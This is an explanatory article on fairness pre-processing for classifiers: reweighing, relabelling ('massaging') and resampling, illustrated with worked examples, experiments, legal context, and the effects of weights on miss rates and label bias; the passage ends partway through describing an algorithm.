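# Pre-processing methods for fairer machine learning: reweighing, optimised pre-processing and their extension to graph neural networks

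## Unfair training data and the point at which pre-processing acts

Fairness pre-processing changes a dataset before training so that the model repeats less of the discrimination in the data. Researchers developed the techniques for tables with one row per person and for decisions such as hiring and lending. Some techniques give certain rows more weight (reweighing is the best known of these), some change labels or feature values, and some rewrite features and labels together by solving an optimisation problem. Later work applies the same ideas to graph neural networks, which make predictions about the members of a network from their features and connections.

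Most of these models are classifiers, which take a person's features, such as education or hours worked, and return a label, such as hire or reject. Training searches for the rule whose outputs best match the labels in past records. For a decision tree, which is a sequence of questions about the features, the training algorithm picks the questions that best separate positive records from negative ones. Training doesn't check whether the recorded labels were right. If the label means "the manager hired this person", the most accurate rule is the one that best reproduces the manager's decisions, including the prejudiced ones.

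### How discrimination gets into the records

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes three situations in which unfair training data causes trouble. In one, an employment bureau has years of data on candidates and wants a model to match people to jobs. A match counts as successful if the company hired the applicant, but companies systematically favoured white men for senior posts. The labels therefore reflect this preference as well as who suits the job, which is all the model should learn.

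Their next case involves no prejudice. Researchers survey patients in different hospitals with vague questions, such as whether the patient is anxious. One interviewer, working around Eindhoven, diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others do, so a model trained on the pooled answers learns to associate living in Eindhoven with anxiety. Here the region is the protected attribute. The analyst treats the regional difference as an artefact based on a judgement from outside the data that interviewers probably differ more than patients do.

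The remaining case is harder. A borrower whose family can help with repayments is a safer risk, but the bank has no record of family support. If such support is more common in some ethnic groups than in others, the bank can predict defaults more accurately by using ethnicity as a proxy, but doing so is illegal. Similarly, male drivers have more accidents, but the European Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that car insurers could no longer charge women less from 21 December 2012.

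In the mortgage case the labels are correct, and making the model fairer does reduce its accuracy. The labels in the bureau and hospital cases are suspect, so a model that scores lower against them may not be making worse predictions. Datasets rarely include information about which case applies.

### The measures

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which outcomes should not depend. Write S for it, with S = 1 for the favoured group and S = 0 for the other. Write Y = 1 for a positive recorded label and Ŷ = 1 for a positive prediction. The base rate of a group is the share of its members with the positive label:

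base rate of group s = P(Y = 1 | S = s)

Kamiran and Calders use a table of ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women got the job, so the base rates are 0.8 and 0.4.

The demographic parity gap compares how often the model gives each group a positive prediction, regardless of the recorded labels:

demographic parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)

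The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people whose recorded label is positive:

equal opportunity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0)

Suppose a model selects three of the five men and one of the five women, and all four got the job in the records. It has selected 60% of the men and 20% of the women, so the demographic parity gap is 0.4. It has selected three of the four men who got the job (0.75) and one of the two women who did (0.5), so the equal opportunity gap is 0.25.

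Kamiran and Calders call the demographic parity gap "discrimination", and they also compute it on recorded labels, which gives 0.4 for the ten applicants before any model exists. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so their gaps are negative, and others divide one rate by the other. The ratio of the two base rates here is 0.5. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.8, well above this ratio, for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that harms one group disproportionately whatever its intent.

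### Why the two gaps pull apart

Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of its positives that the model finds, and f the share of its negatives that the model wrongly accepts. The share of the group with a positive prediction is then

p·t + (1 − p)·f

If a model has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups, its demographic parity gap is (t − f) × (p₁ − p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' base rates. For the applicants, whose base rates differ by 0.4, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 give a gap of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even though the equal opportunity gap is zero. If the base rates differ and the error rates are the same in both groups, the gap disappears only when t = f, which means the predictions carry no information about the label.

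Both gaps can close if the false positive rates are allowed to differ, although people sometimes call this impossible. In the example, a model that keeps t = 0.8 for everyone and f = 0.2 for men would need f = 0.6 for women. It would have to accept 60% of the women recorded as unsuccessful but only 20% of such men. An ordinary classifier would do this only by chance.

Reducing the demographic parity gap also lowers accuracy if the classifier starts out perfect, meaning that it reproduces every recorded label. Kamiran and Calders prove that each point taken off the gap then lowers accuracy by at least min(n₁, n₀)/n points, where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes and n is their sum. If the total number of positive predictions has to stay fixed, because jobs or loans are limited, the loss is 2·(n₁/n)·(n₀/n) points. The Census Income data, a standard test set drawn from US census records, has 32,650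 men and 16,192 women and a gap of 19.45 points in the share earning over $50,000. Closing that gap would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by about 6.4 points, or 8.6 with the total fixed. Imperfect classifiers that produce scores can lose less accuracy at first, because changing their least certain predictions sometimes corrects a mistake.

Requiring both measures lowers accuracy further. In a large pool with the applicants' base rates, equal numbers of men and women, and offers fixed at 60% of the pool, closing the demographic parity gap alone allows an accuracy of at most 80%. Closing the equal opportunity gap as well lowers that maximum to 70%.

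Which gap deserves priority depends largely on how far one trusts the labels. A model that copied the employment bureau's decisions perfectly would have an equal opportunity gap of zero, because a "true positive" there is just someone the companies chose to hire. The demographic parity gap would reflect the companies' preference, but it would also include differences that have an innocent explanation.

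### Dropping the protected attribute

The obvious remedy is to delete the protected attribute from the data. Kamiran and Calders tested this by training decision trees on four otherwise unaltered datasets, with and without the attribute. The figures are demographic parity gaps in the trees' predictions, in percentage points.

| Dataset | What the tree predicts | With the attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
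| German Credit | good or bad credit risk | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Census Income | income above $50,000 | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and Crimes | high or low violent crime | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch 2001 census | high-level occupation | 34.91 | 17.92 |

On Census Income, where the protected attribute is sex, the gap rose slightly instead of falling when the sex column was deleted. This is partly because the remaining columns include occupation, weekly hours and a relationship field with values such as "husband" and "wife", which still give a tree most of the information in the sex column. On the Dutch data, where the protected attribute is also sex, deletion halved the gap to almost 18 points.

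Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the American practice of refusing mortgages in postal districts where mostly minorities lived. The name suggests that the other columns act as proxies for the missing one. Some surely do, but the experiment can't distinguish a proxy from an ordinary predictor. Weekly hours, for example, would lower the predicted incomes of a group that works fewer paid hours even if they revealed nothing else about sex. One answer is to control the gap within segments, such as applicants to the same department, provided each segment is large enough to support a conclusion. Calmon, Wei and colleagues suggest this in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017) but leave it for later work.

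The distinction may matter less legally than statistically. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, which Kamiran and Calders cite, also covers unfavourable treatment based on a characteristic that generally goes with a person's sex, so deleting the sex column is not a defence. Deleting the correlated columns as well shrinks the gap further but usually lowers accuracy.

### Three points of intervention

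A developer who wants to do more than delete columns can act at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training procedure, typically by adding a penalty for differences between groups to the training loss. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, for example by lowering the cut-off score for one group.

In-processing needs access to the training code and ties the fairness measure to one kind of model. Post-processing with separate cut-offs for each group requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Kamiran and Calders rule out using the group at prediction time in their own methods, because it can amount to reverse discrimination, which an organisation may have to defend in court. They still treat group-specific cut-offs as a theoretical upper limit, because a method that ignores the group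 at prediction time has less information.

Pre-processing is attractive because any learning algorithm can use the cleaned data. Calmon and colleagues point out that an organisation can also build the cleaning into its process for releasing data to others. This independence from the later model is also a weakness, because whoever cleans the data doesn't control how that model uses them. Kamiran and Calders argue only that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data is *likely* to make less discriminatory predictions, and they rely on experiments to test whether it does.

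All of these methods need data on which group each person belongs to, which deleting the column was meant to avoid. Kamiran and Calders use it only during training. Calmon and colleagues' method keeps the group column and, in its standard form, also uses it to transform each new record before prediction. They concede that a model which takes the attribute as an input may count as disparate treatment, the legal term for explicit use of a protected characteristic in a decision.

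### What the law allows

The European Union's rule on using sensitive data to correct bias is now Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced it to replace Article 10(5), and older commentary, such as van Bekkum (2024) in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, uses the old number.

Article 4a concerns "special categories" of personal data. The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* page reproduces, includes racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on it, so a developer who corrects for either needs only to satisfy ordinary data protection law. For the listed categories, providers of high-risk systems may process the data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

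- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits on re-use and up-to-date security measures are in place, including pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gets access to them;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
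- the provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

The old paragraph covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but does not require these additional groups to look for bias. Article 10 does require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

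The ban on sharing is hard to reconcile with publishing cleaned data. A provider that relies on Article 4a to process ethnicity could not hand over a cleaned table that still contains the ethnicity column, and Calmon and colleagues' method keeps that column in its output.

In the United States, by contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 21 July 2026, the regulation expressly excludes disparate impact, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. This weakens a lender's legal reason to measure the demographic parity gap. The rule also restricts credit programmes designed to address racial disparities. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration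 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center. The Center represents them together with the Legal Defense Fund.

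## Reweighing, relabelling and resampling the training data

In *Classifying without discriminating*, presented in February 2009, Kamiran and Calders changed the labels of some records in a credit dataset before training a classifier on it. By December, they and Mykola Pechenizkiy had proposed weighting the records and leaving the labels unchanged, in the workshop paper *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints*. According to *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013), a 2010 paper added a method that selectively copies and deletes records. In a journal paper published online in late 2011 and in print in 2012, Kamiran and Calders compared all of these methods with simply deleting columns.

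In the journal paper, Kamiran and Calders make three assumptions that they call strong. One is that the goal is to find the most accurate classifier with a demographic parity gap of zero, with accuracy measured against the recorded labels. They admit that this is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. But any other measure of accuracy would require guessing which people have the wrong label, and would favour methods that make the same guess.

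They also do not allow the model to use the protected attribute at prediction time. Finally, the share of positive predictions should stay close to the share of positive labels in the data, so every method below takes as much from the men's side as it adds to the women's.

The paper's example of ten job applicants is small enough to work through each method by hand. The score is the estimated chance that the person got the job, according to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent of one another once the label is known. The reweighing method uses the weight.

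| Applicant | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Hired | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | native | high school | board | yes | 98% | 0.75 |
| 2 | M | native | university | board | yes | 89% | 0.75 |
| 3 | M | native | high school | board | yes | 98% | 0.75 |
| 4 | M | non-native | high school | healthcare | yes | 69% | 0.75 |
| 5 | M | non-native | university | healthcare | no | 30% | 2 |
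| 6 | F | non-native | university | education | no | 2% | 0.67 |
| 7 | F | native | high school | education | no | 40% | 0.67 |
| 8 | F | native | none | healthcare | yes | 76% | 1.5 |
| 9 | F | non-native | university | education | no | 2% | 0.67 |
| 10 | F | native | high school | board | yes | 93% | 1.5 |

### Relabelling

Kamiran and Calders call relabelling "massaging". It changes some rejected women to hired and the same number of hired men to rejected. Write n₁ for the number of men, n₀ for the number of women and n for the total. Changing M pairs lowers the men's base rate by M/n₁ and raises the women's by M/n₀, so the gap shrinks by M × n/(n₁ × n₀). To bring it to zero takes

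M = gap × n₁ × n₀ / n

For the ten applicants, M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. If M is not a whole number, the method rounds it up, which leaves a slight gap in the women's favour.

To choose whom to relabel, the method sorts the rejected women from the highest score down and the hired men from the lowest score up, then takes the first M from each list. In this example it picks applicant 7, a rejected woman with a score of 40%, and applicant 4, a hired man with 69%. After their labels are swapped, three of the five men and three of the five women have a positive label. Relabelling the people nearest the decision boundary is meant to disturb the later classifier as little as possible, since their labels were the least certain. The 2009 version used naive Bayes for both the ranking and the final classifier, while the journal paper allows any combination of ranker and classifier.

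For the real Census Income dataset, the same formula gives about 2,100 pairs, so about 4,200 of the 48,842 people would get a new label.

Relabelling to close the gap on one attribute can also widen the gap on another. In the table, five of the six native applicants got the job and one of the four non-natives did, a gap of 58 points. The swap promotes applicant 7, who is native, and demotes applicant 4, who is not. Every native applicant then has a positive label and no non-native does, so closing the gap between the sexes has widened the gap by ethnicity to 100 points. The ten-row table exaggerates the effect, but the mechanism is general. The ranking model learns from the same records, in which natives are hired more often, so it tends to put natives first for promotion and non-natives first for demotion. Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing gender discrimination by pre-processing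 may introduce discrimination by age.

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed a related method in 2011. It compares a person with the most similar people in each group, treats a large difference in outcomes as evidence of discrimination, and relabels until the labels are consistent. Kamiran and Calders think the resulting dataset is probably better legally, because it contains fewer cases of similar people with different outcomes. They doubt it is as suitable for training a fair classifier, and massaging changes fewer labels.

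### Reweighing

Changing labels amounts to falsifying records, even if for a good reason. Reweighing leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts. For a group s and a label c, the weight is

W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so under independence 30% of applicants would be hired women. The actual figure is 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for rejected women, 0.75 for hired men and 2 for the rejected man.

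The proof that this works takes a few lines. Let n(s, c) be the number of records with group s and label c, n(s) the size of the group and n(c) the number of records with the label. The total weight of the combination is the number of records times the weight of each:

n(s, c) × [n(s) × n(c)] / [n × n(s, c)] = n(s) × n(c) / n

The count n(s, c) cancels. Dividing what remains by n gives P(s) × P(c), so group and label are independent in the weighted data. The weights in group s add up to n(s) over both labels, so each group keeps its overall influence. The weighted base rate of every group equals the overall rate, n(+)/n, where n(+) is the number of positive labels. In the table, the hired women weigh 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the rejected women 3 × 0.67 = 2. The hired men weigh 4 × 0.75 = 3 and the rejected man weighs 2. Both sexes have a weighted base rate of 60%.

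The weighted data have this independence, but a model trained on them may not. The independence is also guaranteed only for the attribute used to compute the weights. With these weights, the gap by ethnicity in the table grows from 58 points to 70, a smaller increase than relabelling caused.

The formula simplifies to W(s, c) = P(c) / P(c | s), the overall rate of the label divided by the group's rate, so a weight becomes extreme when the two rates are far apart. On Census Income, about 24% of everyone earns over $50,000 but only 11% of women do, so each high-earning woman gets a weight of about 2.2, while the other three weights lie between 0.79 and 1.09. If no woman in the data had a positive label, the formula would divide by zero, and there would be no positive examples of women to reweigh. Small groups cause a milder version of the same problem. In the table, applicant 5 is the only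 rejected man and carries a fifth of the total weight.

A learner that works from counts can use the weights directly by adding them up instead of counting records. Kamiran and Calders also describe reweighing as a form of cost-sensitive learning, in which mistakes on some records are penalised more than mistakes on others. The method has no settings to tune and needs no ranking model. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, implements it by computing one weight for each combination of group and label and attaching the weights to the dataset.

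### Resampling

For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders copy and delete records instead. They split the data into four parts by group and label, then resize each part to its number of records times its weight. Among the applicants, the number of hired women rises from two to three, rejected women fall from three to two, hired men fall from four to three, and rejected men rise from one to two.

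Uniform sampling draws the required number of records at random, with replacement, from each part. Kamiran and colleagues describe a looser variant that draws from the whole table, with each record's chance of selection proportional to its weight. A record with weight 2.4 is then four times as likely to be selected in any draw as one with weight 0.6. This variant removes the gap only on average, whereas resizing each part separately removes it exactly, apart from rounding.

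Like relabelling, preferential sampling uses a ranking model to find the people nearest the boundary. It copies their records to enlarge a part and deletes them to shrink one. In the example, it copies applicant 8, who has the lowest score of the hired women, and applicant 5, the only rejected man. It deletes applicants 7 and 4, whose labels massaging changed. The gap by ethnicity is again 100 points.

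The published pseudocode for preferential sampling seems to contain a misprint. Its last step, which adds copies of rejected men, subtracts the rounded weight of the rejected women, but according to the description it should subtract that of the rejected men. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would add far too many copies.

Preferential sampling assumes that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, describe a model in which this is true. A decision-maker scores each candidate on merit, adds a fixed bonus b for men, subtracts b for women, and accepts everyone above a threshold. Someone far from the threshold gets the same decision with or without the bias, so only people within b of it can have the wrong label. The paper cites experimental work in the social sciences that is consistent with this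 model. The model would not fit an employer who refused to consider women, since the best-qualified women would then have the most clearly wrong labels.

### Why accuracy falls, and why scores help

Kamiran and Calders proved that a perfect classifier loses accuracy in proportion to the gap it removes. The proof is short and uses the same arithmetic as the formula for M. The gap shrinks when the classifier accepts a woman with a negative label, which raises the women's rate by 1/n₀, or rejects a man with a positive label, which lowers the men's rate by 1/n₁. Each mistake lowers accuracy by 1/n. Accuracy falls least when all the mistakes are in the smaller group, where each one changes the rate most. Each point of gap removed then lowers accuracy by min(n₁, n₀)/n points. If the number of positive predictions has to stay fixed, the mistakes must come in pairs, one of each kind. A pair lowers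 accuracy by 2/n and closes n/(n₁ × n₀) of the gap, so each point of gap removed lowers accuracy by 2 × (n₁/n) × (n₀/n) points. With five men and five women, both formulas give 0.5, so removing the 40-point gap lowers accuracy by 20 points, or two applicants out of ten.

The trade-off is less steep for real classifiers because they already make mistakes. Suppose we randomly flip some predictions of a classifier with accuracy a, within each group and predicted label. Each flip makes a correct prediction wrong with probability a and a wrong prediction correct with probability 1 − a, so the expected loss per flip is 2a − 1, compared with 1 for a perfect classifier. Kamiran and Calders prove that both slopes shrink by this factor, which is 0.72 for a classifier with 86% accuracy.

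Using scores to choose which predictions to change works better than flipping them at random. If a score is a reliable probability, rejecting a person with a score of 55% reduces the number of correct predictions by 0.1 on average, compared with 0.9 for someone at 95%. Accuracy therefore falls slowly at first, then faster as the doubtful cases run out. Kamiran and Calders tested this experimentally rather than deriving it analytically, using Census Income with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the majority label of the most similar training records) and naive Bayes. In each case, moving separate cut-off scores for men and women did considerably better than random flipping.

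Relabelling and preferential sampling also focus on borderline cases, but in the training data, where the paper allows methods to use group membership.

### The experiments

Kamiran and Calders ran their main tests on three datasets from their column-deletion experiment: Census Income, the Dutch 2001 census, and Communities and Crimes. They cut the Dutch data from 189,725 records to 60,420 by removing minors, people in some mid-level professions and people of unknown profession. In Communities and Crimes, each of the 1,994 rows describes an American community, and the protected attribute is whether its share of black residents passes a threshold.

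They combined five ways of cleaning the data (relabelling with two ranking models, reweighing, uniform sampling and preferential sampling) with five classifiers (naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers using one, three or seven neighbours). All ran with default settings. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on untreated data, and on data with the protected attribute and one or more of the columns most correlated with it removed.

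Each test used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Only the nine training parts were cleaned, so the accuracy and gap were measured on unaltered records, like those a deployed model would receive.

On Census Income, preferential sampling cut the decision tree's gap from 16.48 points to 3.32 and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. By the formula for random flipping, removing that much of the gap should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points if the number of positive predictions is held fixed, or 3.1 if it is not, but accuracy fell by only 1.75 points. The tree could use sex at prediction time in these runs. Kamiran and colleagues report very similar results when it could not, with pre-processing cutting the gap from 16.65 points to 3.32 and accuracy from 86.01% to 84.44%. For the classifier with seven neighbours,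 preferential sampling cut the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11.

On Census Income, relabelling and preferential sampling gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and the gap. Kamiran and Calders write that reweighing and uniform sampling "fall behind Massaging but also show reasonable performance", and reweighing did keep accuracy high. These two methods probably did less well because they treat everyone with the same group and label alike, whether the case is clear-cut or doubtful, but Kamiran and Calders did not test this separately. Almost every combination of method and classifier still beat deleting columns. On the other two datasets, the gap started at around 40 points and the methods lowered it considerably with little loss of accuracy.

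*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) later tested reweighing on data with artificially added bias and reached a similar conclusion. For classifiers trained on a whole dataset at once, reweighing had the second-best fairness in 9 of 16 cases. Fairness improved modestly compared with no treatment, and the classifier's performance fell in every scenario.

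Cleaning the training data reduced the gap more in unstable classifiers, whose predictions change a lot when a few training records change. Kamiran and Calders relabelled Census Income and varied the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19. Both the gap and the accuracy rose with the number of neighbours, although the gap never exceeded 4 points. This makes sense because a classifier that copies its single nearest neighbour reproduces every changed label, while one that takes a vote among 19 outvotes many of them. They advise choosing an unstable classifier if the smallest gap matters most and a stable one if accuracy does.

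Since clean data don't guarantee a fair model, Kamiran and colleagues also tried post-processing, which lets a developer keep adjusting the model until the gap on a validation set is gone. They changed the predictions at some of a decision tree's leaves and reduced the gap to zero with reasonable accuracy.

### When part of the gap has an explanation

All of these methods aim to remove the whole gap between groups, even if part of it has a legitimate cause. Žliobaitė and colleagues argue that this can discriminate against the favoured group. In the census data, women work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. A model that predicted the same average income for both would predict a lower income for men than for women who work the same hours.

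They illustrate the alternative with a fictitious university that has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine, which is harder to enter, attracts 800 of the women and 200 of the men, while computer science attracts 200 of the women and 800 of the men. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, the university accepts 19% of women and 41% of men, a gap of 22 percentage points.

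Measuring how much of this gap is unfair requires the acceptance rate that each programme would have had without bias. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the plain average of the two sexes' rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. They don't use the actual overall rate because most applicants to medicine are women whom the bias held back, so the actual rate of 17% makes medicine look more selective than it is. At 20% and 40%, men would still have an overall acceptance rate of 36% and women 24%. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 of the 22 points, and the other 10 are discrimination.

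Their methods, local massaging and local preferential sampling, correct each programme separately. For this university, relabelling everyone together would take 110 promotions and 110 demotions, while correcting each programme to its fair rate takes 50 of each and leaves the 12 explained points in place.

The method can't determine from the data what counts as an explanation, so Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that decision to the law or to domain experts. Working hours might explain a difference in salaries, but a column that records "husband" or "wife" is too close to sex itself to qualify. They also assume that all discrimination in the records is direct. If teachers had steered women away from computer science, the 12 explained points would partly result from discrimination too, and the local methods would preserve them.

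### Tests against fair labels

Measuring accuracy against fair labels requires a dataset with both the biased labels and the right ones. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, built one from the records of 856 students, using whether each student passed an exam as the right label. For the biased labels, they asked people to predict this outcome from a student's features, after priming them in a way that biased their predictions against male students.

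*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) compares massaging with a new method on this dataset and on synthetic data. The new method requires the developer to write down how the bias arose, for example that 10% of creditworthy people from a poor neighbourhood did not get a loan. The classifier then learns to predict the fair label underlying the recorded one.

On the synthetic data, massaging and the other standard remedies generally closed the gap but were less accurate on the fair labels. When the groups really did differ, the standard remedies still forced the gap to zero, whereas the new method kept the difference. On the student data, Adriaensen and colleagues found that scoring the standard remedies on the biased labels made them look better than they were. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it started with the correct rate of bias, which a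 developer would normally have to estimate from a sample with both biased and fair labels. However, small errors in that rate did little harm.

Massaging can close the gap without making the labels more correct. Suppose that, among the ten applicants, the men's labels are all right, but two of the three rejected women, including applicant 7, were rejected because of prejudice. The fair base rate is then 80% for both sexes, and the table has two wrong labels. Massaging corrects applicant 7's label but changes a qualified man's label to rejected, and the other woman's label stays wrong. The gap is now zero, but the table still has two wrong labels. This happens because massaging must keep the total number of positive labels the same. That constraint suits a bank with a fixed number of loans, but it prevents massaging from fully correcting records in which prejudice led only to wrongful rejections.

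## What the weights do to the trained model

Reweighing makes group and label independent in the weighted training data. Its effect on the trained model depends on the kind of model, and for logistic regression the effect has a short formula. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and treats the sum of the results as the log-odds of a positive label. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit p, are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). They are zero when p is 50%, the usual cut-off for a positive prediction.

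### One shift for everyone in a group

Consider the people in group s who share the features x. An unweighted model estimates their odds as the number of positive records among them divided by the number of negative ones. Reweighing counts each positive record W(s, 1) times and each negative record W(s, 0) times, so it multiplies the odds by W(s, 1)/W(s, 0). Each weight is the overall rate of the label divided by the group's rate, so this factor is the overall odds divided by the group's odds. On the log scale:

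shift for group s = logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | S = s)

The shift does not depend on the features x, so it is the same for everyone in the group. A logistic regression with a column for the group can absorb the shift in that column's coefficient and leave the other coefficients unchanged. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula and its conditions: a large sample, a model of the right form, and no penalty on large coefficients.

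Among the ten job applicants, six were hired, so the overall odds of being hired are 6/4 = 1.5. The women's odds are 2/3 and the men's are 4. The weights multiply the women's odds by 1.5/(2/3) = 2.25 and the men's by 1.5/4 = 0.375, so both become 1.5, a 60% chance of being hired.

Ten records are too few for the formula to hold exactly, but applying the factors to the applicants' scores shows how they affect individuals. Applicant 7, a rejected woman, goes from 40% to 60%. Applicant 4, a hired man, goes from 69% to about 45%. Nobody else crosses 50%, so the model would select three men and three women instead of four men and two women. Massaging swaps the labels of the same two applicants.

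Multiplying the women's odds by 2.25 in effect lowers their cut-off from 50% to 31%, and the men's factor raises theirs to 73%. So for a logistic regression that takes group as an input, reweighing amounts to using a separate cut-off for each group, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid.

If group is not an input to the model, everyone with features x gets the same score. The factor is then a blend of the two groups' factors and depends on who has those features. The weights therefore raise the score of a man whose record looks like a typical woman's and lower the score of a woman whose record looks like a typical man's.

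### Which group bears the cost

The formula moves every group's base rate towards the overall rate, so it lowers the rate of any group that starts above it. Ionescu and colleagues measured how this affects people who really are positive cases, using simulated data in which they knew every label was right.

In each of 3,000 repetitions, they drew 10,000 records for each of six conditions. Each record consisted of a group, three features unrelated to the group, and an outcome such as an illness. The conditions combined two sizes for group A, 20% or 50% of the records, with three base rates for that group, 7%, 10% or 13.5%. Group B's base rate was always 10%. They trained six classifiers on 70% of the records, with and without weights, and tested them on the rest with a cut-off of 50%. The classifiers were logistic regression with and without a penalty on large coefficients, a decision tree,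 two methods that combine many trees (a random forest and gradient boosting), and a small neural network.

The main measure is the miss rate, the share of real cases that the model fails to flag. It equals one minus the true positive rate, so a difference in miss rates between groups is an equal opportunity gap.

When the base rates were equal, the weights changed almost nothing. When they differed, the weights narrowed both gaps, partly because the model missed more cases in the group with the higher base rate. The table gives the results for unpenalised logistic regression.

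| Group with the higher base rate | Shift in log-odds | Rise in miss rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of records (13.5% against 10%) | −0.26 | 6.1 | 82 |
| 50% of records (13.5% against 10%) | −0.16 | 3.6 | 48 |
| 50% of records (10% against 7%) | −0.18 | 5.3 | 53 |
| 80% of records (10% against 7%) | −0.07 | 2.0 | 20 |

In the first row, the miss rate of the group with the higher base rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. That rise accounts for 74% of the narrowing of the gap, and the rest came from finding more cases in the other group. The rise's share was 42% when the groups were the same size and 15% when the group with the higher base rate was the majority. Small groups with a high base rate lose most because the overall rate is close to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group's rate has further to move. For the same reason, a small group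 with a low base rate benefited, with its miss rate falling by 11.2 points.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition. The first row shows why. Positive predictions in the minority group fell by about 154 per 10,000 members. If 82 of those were real cases, the other 72 or so were false alarms, so the group had only about ten more mistakes per 10,000 members. Someone who monitored only accuracy and the gap between groups would conclude that the weights had improved fairness with no downside.

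When the minority had the higher base rate, the weights raised its miss rate by between 3.9 points (gradient boosting) and 6.2 points (penalised logistic regression). The decision tree's miss rates in that condition differed by only 0.3 points between the groups before weighting, and the weights created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

The demographic parity gap only halved, for example from 4.1 points to 2.1, because of how the simulation was designed. Members of the two groups with the same features differed by 0.7 in log-odds, but the groups' base rates differed by only 0.34 in log-odds, since averaging over people with very different risks shrinks the difference. The weights remove the 0.34 difference and leave the rest.

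Ionescu and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rates before and after weighting. They also suggest separate cut-offs that equalise the miss rates directly, though they did not test these.

### When the records undercount a group's cases

The simulation assumes that the labels are right, and Ionescu and colleagues stress that the conclusion can reverse when they are not. In their example, members of racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be offered screening or treatment for postpartum depression, so the records may miss many of their cases. These groups then appear to have a low base rate, and reweighing raises their predicted risk, which may bring it closer to the truth.

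*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that weights can undo this kind of error completely under certain conditions. Suppose that half the people in each group are qualified, and that the best possible rule classifies 90% of people correctly. Suppose also that half of the qualified people in group B were wrongly labelled negative. Among the people in B whom the best rule would accept, only 45% have a positive label, so a classifier that follows the majority label rejects all of them.

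Multiplying the weight of B's positive records by 3 corrects this by raising B's weighted base rate from 25% to A's 50%. Positive records now outweigh negative ones by 1.35 to 0.55 among the people in B whom the best rule would accept, and negative records outweigh positive ones by 0.95 to 0.15 among those it would reject. The classifier therefore recovers the best rule.

This works because the two groups have the same true base rate, which Ionescu and colleagues do not assume in their simulations. Reweighing would instead move both groups to the overall recorded rate, lowering A's scores even though A's labels were right.

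Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, generalise the idea. They assume that unbiased labels exist and satisfy the chosen fairness measure, such as demographic parity. The people who recorded the labels tried to be accurate but were biased by some fixed amount, so the recorded labels are as close to the unbiased ones as that amount of bias allows. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For demographic parity, the weights in their algorithm imply that

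unbiased odds at x = recorded odds at x × e^λ

with one number λ for each group. For someone who belongs to several groups, such as women and Black people, the numbers add up. This is the same kind of shift as in reweighing, but here λ comes from trial and error:

1. Set every λ to zero and train a classifier.
2. Compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate. Raise λ for groups below it and lower λ for groups above it.
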